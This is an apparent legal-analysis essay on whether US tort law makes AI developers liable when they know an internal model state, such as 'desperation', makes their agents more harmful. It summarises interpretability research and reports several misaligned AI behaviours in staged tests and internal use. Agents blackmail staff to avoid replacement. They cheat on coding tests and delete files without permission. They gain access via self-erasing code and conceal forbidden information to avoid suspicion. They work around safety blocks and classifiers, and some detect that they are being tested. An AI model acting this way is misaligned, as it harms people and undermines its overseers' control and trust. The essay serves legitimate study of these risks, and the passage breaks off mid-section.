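# Legal duties of AI developers who know that an internal model state makes their agents more harmful

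## What is the legal question, and which rules could answer it?

A large language model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that engineers write line by line. Much of it depends on patterns of internal activity that researchers in a field called interpretability have only recently learned to find. Strengthening some of these patterns makes a model more likely to cheat or blackmail someone in a test. If a company discovers such a pattern in its own model and releases the model anyway, what does it owe, and to whom, because of what it knows? No court appears to have decided this question as of early December 2026. In the United States, the answer would come mainly from tort law, which lets people who have suffered harm sue those whose wrongful conduct caused it.

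### The email agent, an invented case

A developer trains a language model and sells it as an email agent that reads a firm's mail and drafts and sends replies. Before release, the developer's researchers test the agent in staged scenarios at fictional companies, and in some of them the agent blackmails an employee. The researchers trace part of this behavior to one internal state of the model. When they artificially strengthen the state, the agent blackmails more often. They also notice that the state rises without this intervention when the agent reads that another system is about to replace it. They record all this in an internal memo. The developer then releases the model and includes a shorter account in the system card, the document published with a model to report its tests and known risks.

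Some months later, the agent is working at a customer's firm. It reads emails showing that the firm plans to replace it and that an employee is having an affair. It writes to the employee and threatens to expose the affair unless the firm cancels the replacement. The employee suffers serious distress and leaves the job.

The office part of this story is fictional, but the laboratory part closely resembles research in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which describes tests on an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

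An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails or running code, with little human direction. In November, four organisations sued five AI companies. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), uses OpenAI's definition of an agent as a system that can "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf".

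An internal state is a measurable pattern of activity inside a model while it runs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers to produce the next word. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's summary, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories about characters who felt a given emotion. They averaged the model's activity over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. After some cleaning, this left a direction in the numbers specific to that emotion, such as desperation or calm. Each direction is named after the emotion in its stories, and the paper expressly does not claim that the model feels anything.

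A probe is a small detector that measures how far the model's activity at a given moment, *h*, points along that direction, *v*, and so whether the state is present. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + *av*, where the researcher picks the strength *a*; a negative *a* weakens the state. A probe reading that rises just before a threat shows only that the state and the threat occur together, whereas steering tests whether the state helps to produce the threat.

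### Where the rules come from

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and most of it was made by judges deciding individual cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that legislatures later passed statutes that add to the judges' rules or limit them. The employee's prospects therefore depend partly on which state's law applies. California is the natural example because many leading developers have their headquarters there and the state has already legislated on AI and liability.

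Lawyers manage the variety with Restatements, volumes that set out the common rules of a field in numbered sections. The American Law Institute, a private body of professors, judges and practitioners, writes them. A Restatement's rules bind nobody until a court adopts them, but courts have adopted many of them. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform (2011), a business group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, complained that the Restatement of Torts is "the Holy Grail" for most American judges.

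The American Law Institute has no Restatement for AI. When it took up the subject in 2024, Mark Geistfeld, one of the two law professors leading the work, explained that the courts had not yet decided enough cases to restate. Its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* is therefore a more forward-looking kind of document, and the project's advisers were scheduled to meet on 26 June 2026. Even a finished text might not help the employee much, because the project covers bodily injury and property damage, and the employee has suffered neither.

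Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, Kovacs (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, that experts doubt existing law covers agents that go rogue, and that Congress is drafting bills. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the gaps in the law are widest for the companies that develop the models.

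### Negligence

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The plaintiff must prove five elements, each as more likely than not: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage. Some lists combine the two kinds of cause. Under the shorter version given to California juries, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the plaintiff must show that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it.

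A duty of care is usually easy to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty of reasonable care towards everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. This duty does not depend on a contract, so it doesn't matter that the employee never agreed to anything with the developer. It covers injury to people and their property, but its coverage of emotional harm is more limited. States also differ on how a duty is established. In Arizona, the plaintiff must prove in every case that a duty exists, and courts do not consider foreseeability when deciding whether it does, though courts elsewhere still do.

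Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Section 3 of the Third Restatement, reprinted in H2O's open casebook *Breach of Duty*, lists three main factors: the likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would have reduced the risk. California's general rule, section 1714(a) of its Civil Code, refers more simply to a lack of "ordinary care or skill". The test is objective. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) compares the developer with a reasonably prudent AI modeller who knows the commonly used techniques, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of them. Following industry custom does not by itself prove reasonable care, because a whole industry can fall short of it. But Choi would not expect the reasonable modeller to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice, and much of interpretability is still at that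 stage.

Under section 26 of the Third Restatement, reproduced in Reynolds and Scales (2010), conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The conduct in question is the developer's, so the employee has to prove more than that the agent sent the threat. The employee has to prove that the threat would not have come if the developer had taken reasonable care.

Proximate cause then excludes liability for consequences that were too remote or unforeseeable. Scholars disagree about how this limit applies to AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that neither developer nor user can predict which error a model will make or which sequence of steps an agent will take, and that foreseeability risks becoming a fiction which courts apply after the fact. Choi in effect replies that only the general nature of an injury has to be foreseeable, not the precise manner in which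 it happens. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a model that breaks into bank accounts after its user tells it to make money. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable, since the possibility was at least arguably foreseeable. The email agent's developer is in a weaker position than the developer in that example, because it had already seen the agent make much the same kind of threat.

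Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule is narrow. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee could find no defendant who had ever won with this defence, and it stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. Business groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, but the enacted section expressly lets defendants present all three.

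The employee's claim looks weakest on damage. Negligence law developed around physical injury and property damage. Choi notes that claims for emotional distress often fail without a physical impact or physical symptoms, although courts have relaxed this requirement somewhat. Plaintiffs can recover lost wages that result from a physical injury, but lost wages alone are pure economic loss, which most courts leave to contract law.

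Intentional infliction of emotional distress is a separate tort that would fit a human blackmailer well. It requires extreme and outrageous conduct by someone who meant to cause severe anguish or, in many states, recklessly risked causing it. The developer did not mean to cause anguish, but a plaintiff's lawyer would want to read the memo partly for evidence of recklessness.

### Defective products and strict liability

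Negligence is about fault. Under strict liability a defendant pays for harm it caused even if it took every possible care. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, from 1965, applied this idea to sellers of products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, and most states adopted it. The Third Restatement of 1998 then sorted defects into three kinds, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, sets out:

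- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as one truck in ten thousand with a badly fitted bolt.
- A design defect exists when the seller could have reduced the foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and leaving that design out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe.

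Whether a defect is classed as a manufacturing defect or a design defect can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas jury blamed a manufacturing defect for a pickup truck's crash and awarded its owner $215,380. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that a manufacturing defect must be a deviation from Ford's own specifications. Without that instruction, the jury might have held Ford liable for the truck's design, which in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

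Only manufacturing defects still carry fully strict liability. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) told its clients when the Third Restatement appeared that liability for designs and warnings rests on reasonableness. A plaintiff could argue that the email agent's blackmail departs from what the developer intended and is therefore a manufacturing defect. But the internal state is present in every copy of the model, so design and warning are the more natural categories. Under both, liability depends on the risks, the alternatives and what the developer could foresee. All these theories presuppose that a model is a product, which is disputed. California lets a plaintiff plead ordinary negligence about a product alongside them, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025) covers carelessness in designing or supplying one.

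An older form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add new activities to this category and usually decline to apply the doctrine to an object that is no longer under its maker's control.

Scholars disagree about whether liability should depend on fault. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence can be adequate if no amount of reasonable care removes the risk that agents pose to third parties. An injured person might then have no remedy against a company that took reasonable care. Choi defends negligence, arguing that strict liability makes sense when the party that pays also knows how to prevent the harm, because having to pay gives it a reason to use that knowledge. On this view, if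 developers have no affordable way to avoid the harm, strict liability only penalizes them. A developer that has documented an internal state that makes its agents more harmful falls between these two cases, because it knows more than anyone else about the cause of the danger but may still not know how to remove it.

### Who could sue whom

| Party | In the email-agent case | Claims it might bring or face |
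|---|---|---|
| Third-party victim | The employee | Against the developer: negligence, design defect, failure to warn. Against the firm: careless deployment or supervision of the agent. |
| Deployer | The customer's firm | Against the developer: breach of contract or warranty, and a contribution to anything it pays the employee. |
| User | The member of staff who sets the agent's tasks | Could face a claim for careless instructions; could bring one if the agent had threatened them instead. |
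| Developer | The company that trained and released the model | The main defendant. Can argue that the firm or the user shares the fault. |

In most states, workers' compensation, an insurance scheme for injuries at work, replaces negligence suits by employees against their own employer. Whether it covers purely mental harm varies. The employee therefore has more reason to sue the developer than an outsider would if the agent had threatened them instead.

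An outsider could first try to hold the deployer liable. In one case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger $812.02. The decision does not bind American courts, and it concerned bad information rather than a threat, but the California committee cited the case as an example of the defence it wanted to rule out.

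Employers are ordinarily liable for torts that their employees commit in the course of the job. Software is not an employee, so that doctrine, at least on its usual terms, does not make the firm liable for what the agent does, and a plaintiff would need to show that the firm itself was careless. The firm might have given the agent access to every mailbox, or ignored the system card. If so, the developer will argue that the firm should bear part of the loss. *Acting with AI* regards this division of fault as the harder problem, because a general finding that harm was foreseeable may establish a duty but does not settle how much each party should pay.

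### What the developer knew

Actual knowledge is what a person in fact knew. USLawEssentials' *What is constructive knowledge?* gives the example of a host who knows that a backyard shed's roof is rotting but lets guests in anyway. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. A host who never looked at the roof may have constructive knowledge that it is rotting. Under the South Carolina Bar's *§ 31-23 Premises Liability* (2016), a model jury charge, a person has constructive knowledge of a condition if it had existed for so long that someone using reasonable care should have discovered it.

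The memo documents the email agent developer's actual knowledge. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), it is well established in products cases that a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible to prove knowledge or foreseeability. Without the memo, the employee could try to prove knowledge indirectly. *Uccello v. Laudenslayer*, a 1975 California decision about a dog that is quoted in Dog Bite Law's *Actual Knowledge*, allows circumstantial evidence of what a defendant knew, even if the defendant flatly denies it, as long as the inference does not rest on speculation.

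Constructive knowledge matters more for a rival developer that never examined its model's internal states. *Operational Agency* proposes measuring that developer's knowledge partly by what its own system could predict, though courts are free to ignore this academic proposal. On Choi's account of reasonable care, the rival's best argument is that examining internal states was still frontier research when it released its model.

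A developer's knowledge of the same danger can also vary in depth, and three levels are worth distinguishing for the email agent.

The shallowest kind of knowledge is knowledge of the behaviour, where the developer knows that its model sometimes coerces people. A developer can learn this from any test that records a blackmail attempt, without interpretability. Pending litigation over agents already includes allegations of roughly this kind of knowledge. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit accuses OpenAI of failing to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were running amok before a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under section 3 of the Restatement, knowledge of the behaviour bears on how likely and how severe the harm is.

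A developer that knows the mechanism also knows that an internal state raises the rate of coercion and, in the email-agent case, that replacing software can bring that state on. Firms replace software all the time, so the developer can hardly call the trigger unusual. The developer could also monitor the state, and Anthropic suggests that such readings could give early warning that a model is about to misbehave. Knowing the mechanism does not establish whether this monitoring would work well enough in a customer's office.

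A developer knows of a remedy when it has a tested way to reduce the rate of harmful behaviour. It could retrain the model, steer it towards a calmer state, or hold outgoing mail for human review when a probe reading passes a threshold. Such knowledge is directly relevant to the burden of precautions and to whether a reasonable alternative design existed when the developer released the model.

A developer can learn about a harmful behaviour, its mechanism and a remedy in any order. It can retrain a model and see the blackmail nearly disappear without knowing why. It can also understand a mechanism for months without finding a fix that leaves the agent useful. The memo in the email-agent case records the behaviour and the mechanism but no remedy. If it also reported that a modest change had cut the blackmail rate in testing, the same release would be much harder to defend.

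## What do developers know about internal states that raise coercive behaviour?

The closest public counterpart to the memo in the email-agent case is the research Anthropic published on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the subject comes from that research, Anthropic's later system cards, and a few attempts to repeat the work on models that anyone can download. There is good evidence that such internal states exist and that at least one affects behaviour in staged tests, but much less about how strongly they affect agents doing ordinary office work.

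### Desperation and blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers used stories the model had written to extract patterns for 171 emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". A pattern taken from fiction might capture only the style of sad or angry stories, so they checked the patterns on other material. In a large collection of documents, each pattern was strongest in passages clearly linked to its emotion. They also wrote a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol and asks for advice, and varied only the dose. Just before the model's reply, the "afraid" pattern was stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker as the dose rose to life-threatening levels.

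The blackmail test has the same plot as the email-agent case, except that the person having the affair is the chief technology officer in charge of replacing the agent. The "desperate" pattern first rose while the model was reading other people's desperate emails, including one in which the officer begs a colleague to keep quiet. It was active again as the model worked on its own response and spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. The pattern returned to its normal level when the model went back to routine emails.

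The early rise could cause false alarms if developers use the pattern as a warning. Anthropic describes these patterns as "local", meaning that they follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand rather than a lasting mood. Offices produce many desperate emails, so a probe on an email agent could go off because a customer is in trouble.

The researchers tested whether the pattern helped to cause the blackmail by steering the model. Without steering, it blackmailed someone 22% of the time across similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and adding the "calm" pattern lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme replies, including one in capitals that presented the choice as blackmail or death. The 22% figure is not an estimate of what customers faced, because the tests used the early, unreleased snapshot and Anthropic says the released model rarely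 blackmails anyone.

Other emotions had less straightforward effects. Moderately strengthening the "anger" pattern increased blackmail, but strengthening it a lot led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage. A developer that counted only blackmail attempts would score this as an improvement, even though the disclosure also harms the officer. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less. Even in this one test, an unpleasant emotion could restrain the model as well as push it towards harm.

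### Cheating with no sign of distress

The same research covered programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first answer was correct but too slow. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" pattern rose after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed. Steering also changed how often the model cheated across a set of such tasks, with "desperate" increasing cheating and "calm" reducing it.

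The cheating looked different depending on which pattern the researchers changed. When they weakened "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capitals and wondered openly whether it was supposed to cheat, which a supervisor reading the text would probably have noticed. Strengthening "desperate" raised cheating by just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning was composed and methodical, and a supervisor could easily have missed the cheating. Developers therefore have a practical reason to use probes, since a dangerous internal state may not show in what an agent writes.

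Anthropic also warns that training a model to stop expressing emotion might leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to mask them. The company suggests monitoring the patterns and choosing training text with more examples of people who stay composed under pressure. Both are ideas to pursue, and it reports no test of either in a deployed email agent.

### Do other models behave the same way?

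Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outside researchers have had to repeat the work on open models, mostly from Google's Gemma family. Two of these projects tested blackmail directly.

In the smaller study, an independent researcher tested Gemma 3 12B on a version of the replacement-and-affair scenario. The researcher built a "desperate versus calm" direction from 20 pairs of sentences that described the same situation in different emotional tones. Unsteered, the model blackmailed in 67% of runs. Steering it slightly towards calm cut this to 13%, and steering it equally towards desperation raised it to 80%. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs. The percentages fit 15, which would mean that blackmail fell from ten runs to two with calm steering and rose from ten to twelve with desperation steering. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the first less than one time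 in a hundred, but the second is too small to support a conclusion.

The project was well controlled for its size. Steering a model hard enough in any direction can stop blackmail by making its output incoherent, so the researcher also graded whether the replies still made sense. At double strength, steering toward calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of replies coherent, while steering equally hard in four random directions left none coherent. This is decent evidence that the calm direction has a specific effect. But the researcher didn't test random directions at the lower strength that produced the 13%, so the cleanest result has no matching control. The researcher was about 80% confident that the steering effect was real, but only about 50% confident that emotion was the right explanation.

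In the same project, a probe applied at the end of the model's written reasoning could partly distinguish runs that were heading for blackmail from runs that were not. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could not reliably distinguish them at the point where the model first identified that it had leverage. Steering the model along the direction the probe had found barely changed the blackmail rate. A developer could therefore have a warning signal that arrives late and offers no way to fix the problem.

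The larger project, *Gemotions*, applied Anthropic's method to Gemma 4 31B, compressed to fit on a single consumer graphics card. In 100 trials per condition, the unsteered model blackmailed 86 times, compared with 82 when calm was added, 89 when desperation was added and 91 when calm was subtracted. The project's write-up concludes that this spread demonstrates a causal influence, but the differences are too small to establish this. The difference between two rates near 86% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so shifts of three or four points could easily be due to chance. Even the widest gap, between 82% and 91%, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The project also reports no random-direction control.

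This is more a weak test than a negative result. The website Dejan, which lists the raw counts, calls the effects modest and notes that the scenario's framing strongly elicits blackmail. The blackmail rate was already 86%, so it had little room to rise. The project also reports only one steering strength, and stronger steering might have had a larger effect. All three changes were in the direction Anthropic's work predicts, but that could easily happen by chance.

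In June 2026, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues extracted the 171 patterns from two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*. In both, the main way the patterns differed from one another correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at up to 0.76 and 0.83. This structure appeared at different depths in the two models. The researchers did not test what the patterns do by steering the models, and they left to future work whether the models use this structure.

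Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used 205,200 new stories and found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2 27B, a base model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. That fits Anthropic's view that models acquire these patterns from human writing and that later training only changes when the patterns activate. Hollowell also gives a reason to be cautious about the patterns' labels, since at least 52% of the patterns were strongest on pieces of text that carry no concept of their own. In October, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reported the same basic arrangement in all six versions of Gemma 2 examined.

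So a rival developer has reason to expect emotion patterns in its own model, and a published method for finding them. The developer would have to test separately whether those patterns make its model more coercive. The evidence that such patterns can have this effect comes mainly from one unreleased version of Claude, with some support from one small experiment on Gemma.

### Why no single state is the dangerous one

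Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners for cyber defence, shows that developers cannot assume "desperate" is always a bad sign and "calm" always a good one.

The researchers looked at sessions in which Anthropic's staff had used the model as a coding agent and it had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another programmer's work. They cut each record off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering. Strengthening "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and destroy more. Strengthening frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made it deliberate more and destroy less. In the unsteered sessions, positive emotion patterns were on average higher before a destructive action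 than before a harmless pause for thought. Anthropic suspects that positive patterns push the model to act at once and negative ones push it to stop and think.

The same card also describes desperation rising before misbehaviour, much as it had in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one session, the model had to prove an unprovable inequality. The "desperate" pattern rose as its attempts failed and fell when it settled for a trivial special case. It went over that approach 56 times before confidently presenting a wrong proof. In another session, a broken tool returned nothing, and the pattern built up as the model tried 847 times to get a response. The card also reports that such patterns sometimes rose before the model cheated on a task. These sessions were unsteered, so they do not establish that desperation caused the cheating in this model.

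A remedy for one harm may worsen another. The developer in the email-agent case might steer its agent towards calm to prevent blackmail and find that the agent now deletes mail more freely. This is a guess, because the published experiments test the two harms in different Claude models and with different emotion words. But it has some support, because *Gemotions* grouped the patterns in Gemma 4 31B by similarity and found "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" in the same small group.

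Patterns other than emotions can also have unexpected effects. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate components, or features. They label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. In one session, the model had searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening this feature often made the model stop, flag the task as unsafe and refuse to continue. In some other settings, a moderate boost increased the misconduct and a larger one led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and a sense that it is bad.

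A developer also has to keep checking, because training changes what a pattern does. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often shifted during the later stages of training. Its experiments on destructive actions used an earlier version of the model, in which the problem was more pronounced, and it believes that such actions are much rarer and milder in the final version. A memo about an early version is therefore good evidence of what the developer knew about that version, but weaker evidence of what it knew about the product.

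### Is the state an emotion or a reading of the situation?

Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, thinks these results may point to something other than emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) sets out two hypotheses that both fit most of Anthropic's published findings.

One interpretation is that the model has functional emotions, which are internal states that affect its behaviour in some of the ways emotions affect people's. Desperation would then narrow the options the model considers and make extreme measures more likely. If so, a developer can reasonably monitor for desperation and train the model to be calm.

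The second explanation is that the model's representation of its situation drives the behaviour. This includes how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language. A story about someone with no way out is usually also about desperation, so a pattern extracted from desperate characters will partly represent having no way out. Steering with that pattern can then change the behaviour even though the emotion is only a proxy for the cause.

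The difference matters most for monitoring. The 171 emotion patterns are directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Any internal activity *h* can be written as *h* = *e* + *r*, where *e* is a combination of the emotion directions and *r* is the remainder, at right angles to all of them. A probe for an emotion direction *v* computes *h*·*v*, which equals *e*·*v* because *r*·*v* = 0. If the activity that leads to a threat lies mostly in *r*, the readings of every emotion probe can stay low while it builds up.

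Peiris finds several hints for the second hypothesis. In the experiments on destructive actions, paranoia, an emotional state, had the same effect as perfectionism, a personality trait. This makes sense if both push the model into a situation that calls for care. In the failed proof, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented a wrong answer, which fits better if they mark the switch from being stuck to presenting finished work than if they reflect real success. She also argues that if desperation itself drove the cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding more of it should have produced visibly desperate text.

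The last of these is the least convincing. An internal state could change what a model does without changing its tone, and Anthropic reads the same result this way. A defender of functional emotions can also say that different emotions lead to different kinds of misconduct. Peiris replies that this makes the hypothesis hard to falsify, but her own hypothesis has a similar weakness, because almost any result can be redescribed afterwards as a response to some situation. A test on which the two hypotheses make different predictions would help.

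She proposes one, using two episodes that Anthropic documented from early versions of Mythos Preview. In the first, the model needed to edit files it lacked permission to edit. It inserted code into a configuration file to gain access, and designed the code to remove itself after running. In the second, the model was told not to read certain records that contained the answer to its task. It came across the answer by accident, submitted it without saying so, and widened its stated margin of error so the result would not look suspicious. Features that Anthropic associates with concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes. The system card includes no emotion readings for either.

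The test is to run the emotion probes on those same episodes. If the probes stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the relevant activity lies outside the emotion patterns, and a developer that relies on emotion probes will miss it. If the probes show recognizable patterns that track the features, the emotional interpretation remains plausible. Peiris also suggests the reverse check on the cheating episodes, to see whether features linked to cheating become active before or after desperation rises. Peiris notes that Anthropic has the tools for this and may already have the results.

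Neither outcome would invalidate the steering experiments. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised the blackmail rate in that snapshot, whatever the pattern represents, and a developer with that result knows this. The outcome would matter more to a developer that wanted to treat a low desperation reading as proof that its agent was safe, or to a victim who has to prove what caused a particular threat.

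### What later system cards add

Anthropic's more recent system cards report less about emotions and more about what a model's activity represents while it misbehaves. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. "Aware" here refers to what the model's activity represented and need not imply any experience.

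Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) explains how the company now looks for such cases. A tool called a natural language autoencoder translates the model's activity at each point in a text into a short English description. An AI investigator then compares these descriptions with what the model wrote and did. In one session, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows from a live database, and the model used a workaround instead of handing the job back to the user. Just before it acted, the descriptions suggested that the user had already approved the deletion, although nobody had.

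The same card describes sessions in which the model could leave notes for its own later sessions, using a tool whose descriptions referred to "self-preservation". The phrases were descriptive, in the third person, and expressed no wish to survive, though the term sounds close to the motive in the blackmail tests. Anthropic did not regard the behaviour as concerning in itself.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 listed similar findings. In some sessions the model did something that its internal activity represented as wrong or against the rules, then described it as routine. In others it reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the readout suggested that it had already decided. Anthropic concluded that none of this indicated a significant alignment problem in the model.

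Such passages would interest a plaintiff's lawyer, but they have limits as evidence. The activity came from early snapshots, and the investigators worked mostly on sessions that other monitoring had already flagged, so the findings do not show how common the problem is. The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic warned in April that an earlier tool of this type might add details that were not in the model's activity. These analyses do not test whether changing an internal state would have prevented the misconduct.

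### From staged tests to real use

The blackmail scenarios are artificial. Within a few emails, the model encounters a threat to its position, a damaging secret and a deadline. Firms do replace software and employees do have affairs, but an agent will seldom encounter both at once with so few other ways to respond. Steering is also artificial. The "desperate" pattern rose without steering in the blackmail test, and strengthening it through steering increased blackmail, but these results don't show how much of the original 22% blackmail rate was due to the natural rise.

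Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of such detection in 7.6% of the model's turns, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing. In most of those turns, the model's text did not mention being tested. The rate was particularly high in scenarios about self-preservation when facing shutdown, which most resemble the email-agent case. Anthropic found very little test detection in records of its own coding work.

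A model's suspicion that it is being tested could make test results understate the danger or exaggerate it, and it is hard to know which. Anthropic's September card describes sessions in which the model's activity represented the setting as a test and the model behaved well, and others in which the model treated the setting as fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. For Mythos Preview, the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion produced no obvious difference in alignment scores.

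The closest figure to a rate from real work comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It reports the same ceiling for Mythos 5.1, where the cases included exaggerating what a user had authorized. At that ceiling, a million completions could still include up to a hundred such cases. In both models, the misconduct was aimed at finishing the user's task. The figure covers only what the monitoring caught, inside a company that was watching closely. It is not a rate of blackmail and cannot be compared directly with the 22%.

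| Finding | Model | Conditions | What remains unknown about real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "desperate" raises blackmail and cheating; adding "calm" lowers both | Claude Sonnet 4.5; for blackmail, an early unreleased snapshot | Staged scenarios with steering; 22% blackmail rate without it | How often customers' agents make threats, and how much the state's natural rise contributes |
| A push towards calm cuts blackmail from 67% to 13%; a push towards desperation gives 80% | Gemma 3 12B | One scenario; 15 to 20 runs per condition; random-direction control only at double strength | Whether the effect holds in any other setting |
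| Blackmail moves from 86% to 82% with calm and 89% with desperation, which is within noise | Gemma 4 31B, compressed | One scenario; 100 runs per condition; no reported random-direction control | Whether these patterns affect this model's behaviour at all |
| Emotion patterns have a similar arrangement | Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and versions of Gemma 2 | Measurement of the patterns only | Whether the patterns influence what these models do |
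| Positive emotions raise destructive actions; negative emotions lower them | Early version of Claude Mythos Preview | Real internal coding sessions, replayed with steering | Whether the same holds for threats against people, or in the final model |
| Desperation rises before some cheating | Claude Mythos Preview | Observation without steering | Whether desperation causes the cheating |
| Internal activity represents an action as wrong or out of bounds while the model takes it | Early snapshots of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mostly sessions that monitoring had already flagged | How common this is, and whether acting on the readout would prevent harm |
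| The model works around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's internal use | The rate among customers, the cases that monitoring missed, and any rate for blackmail |

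## Does an interpretability finding make the harm foreseeable?

A developer whose agent has blackmailed someone will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen it. That argument can defeat a negligence claim at three points, because foreseeability helps decide whether the developer owed a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the harm was too remote. In the email-agent case, the staged tests alone rebut most of the argument. The interpretability finding has a narrower use, which is to connect what the agent did in the laboratory with what it was likely to do in an office.

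### Duty, which the judge decides

Whether a duty exists is a question of law, so a judge can dismiss a claim for lack of a duty before any jury hears it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that state courts differ widely in how they use foreseeability to decide this question. Oregon's courts in effect presume a duty. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also presume one, but let strong policy reasons displace it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, which gives a developer more room to argue that the particular failure was unforeseeable.

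California starts from the rule that everyone owes ordinary care, and its courts then ask whether to make an exception. They weigh factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap that his host knew about but had not mentioned. They consider how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff was harmed, how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the harm, and how morally blameworthy that conduct was. They also consider whether a duty would prevent future harm, how much it would burden the defendant and the community, and whether insurance is available.

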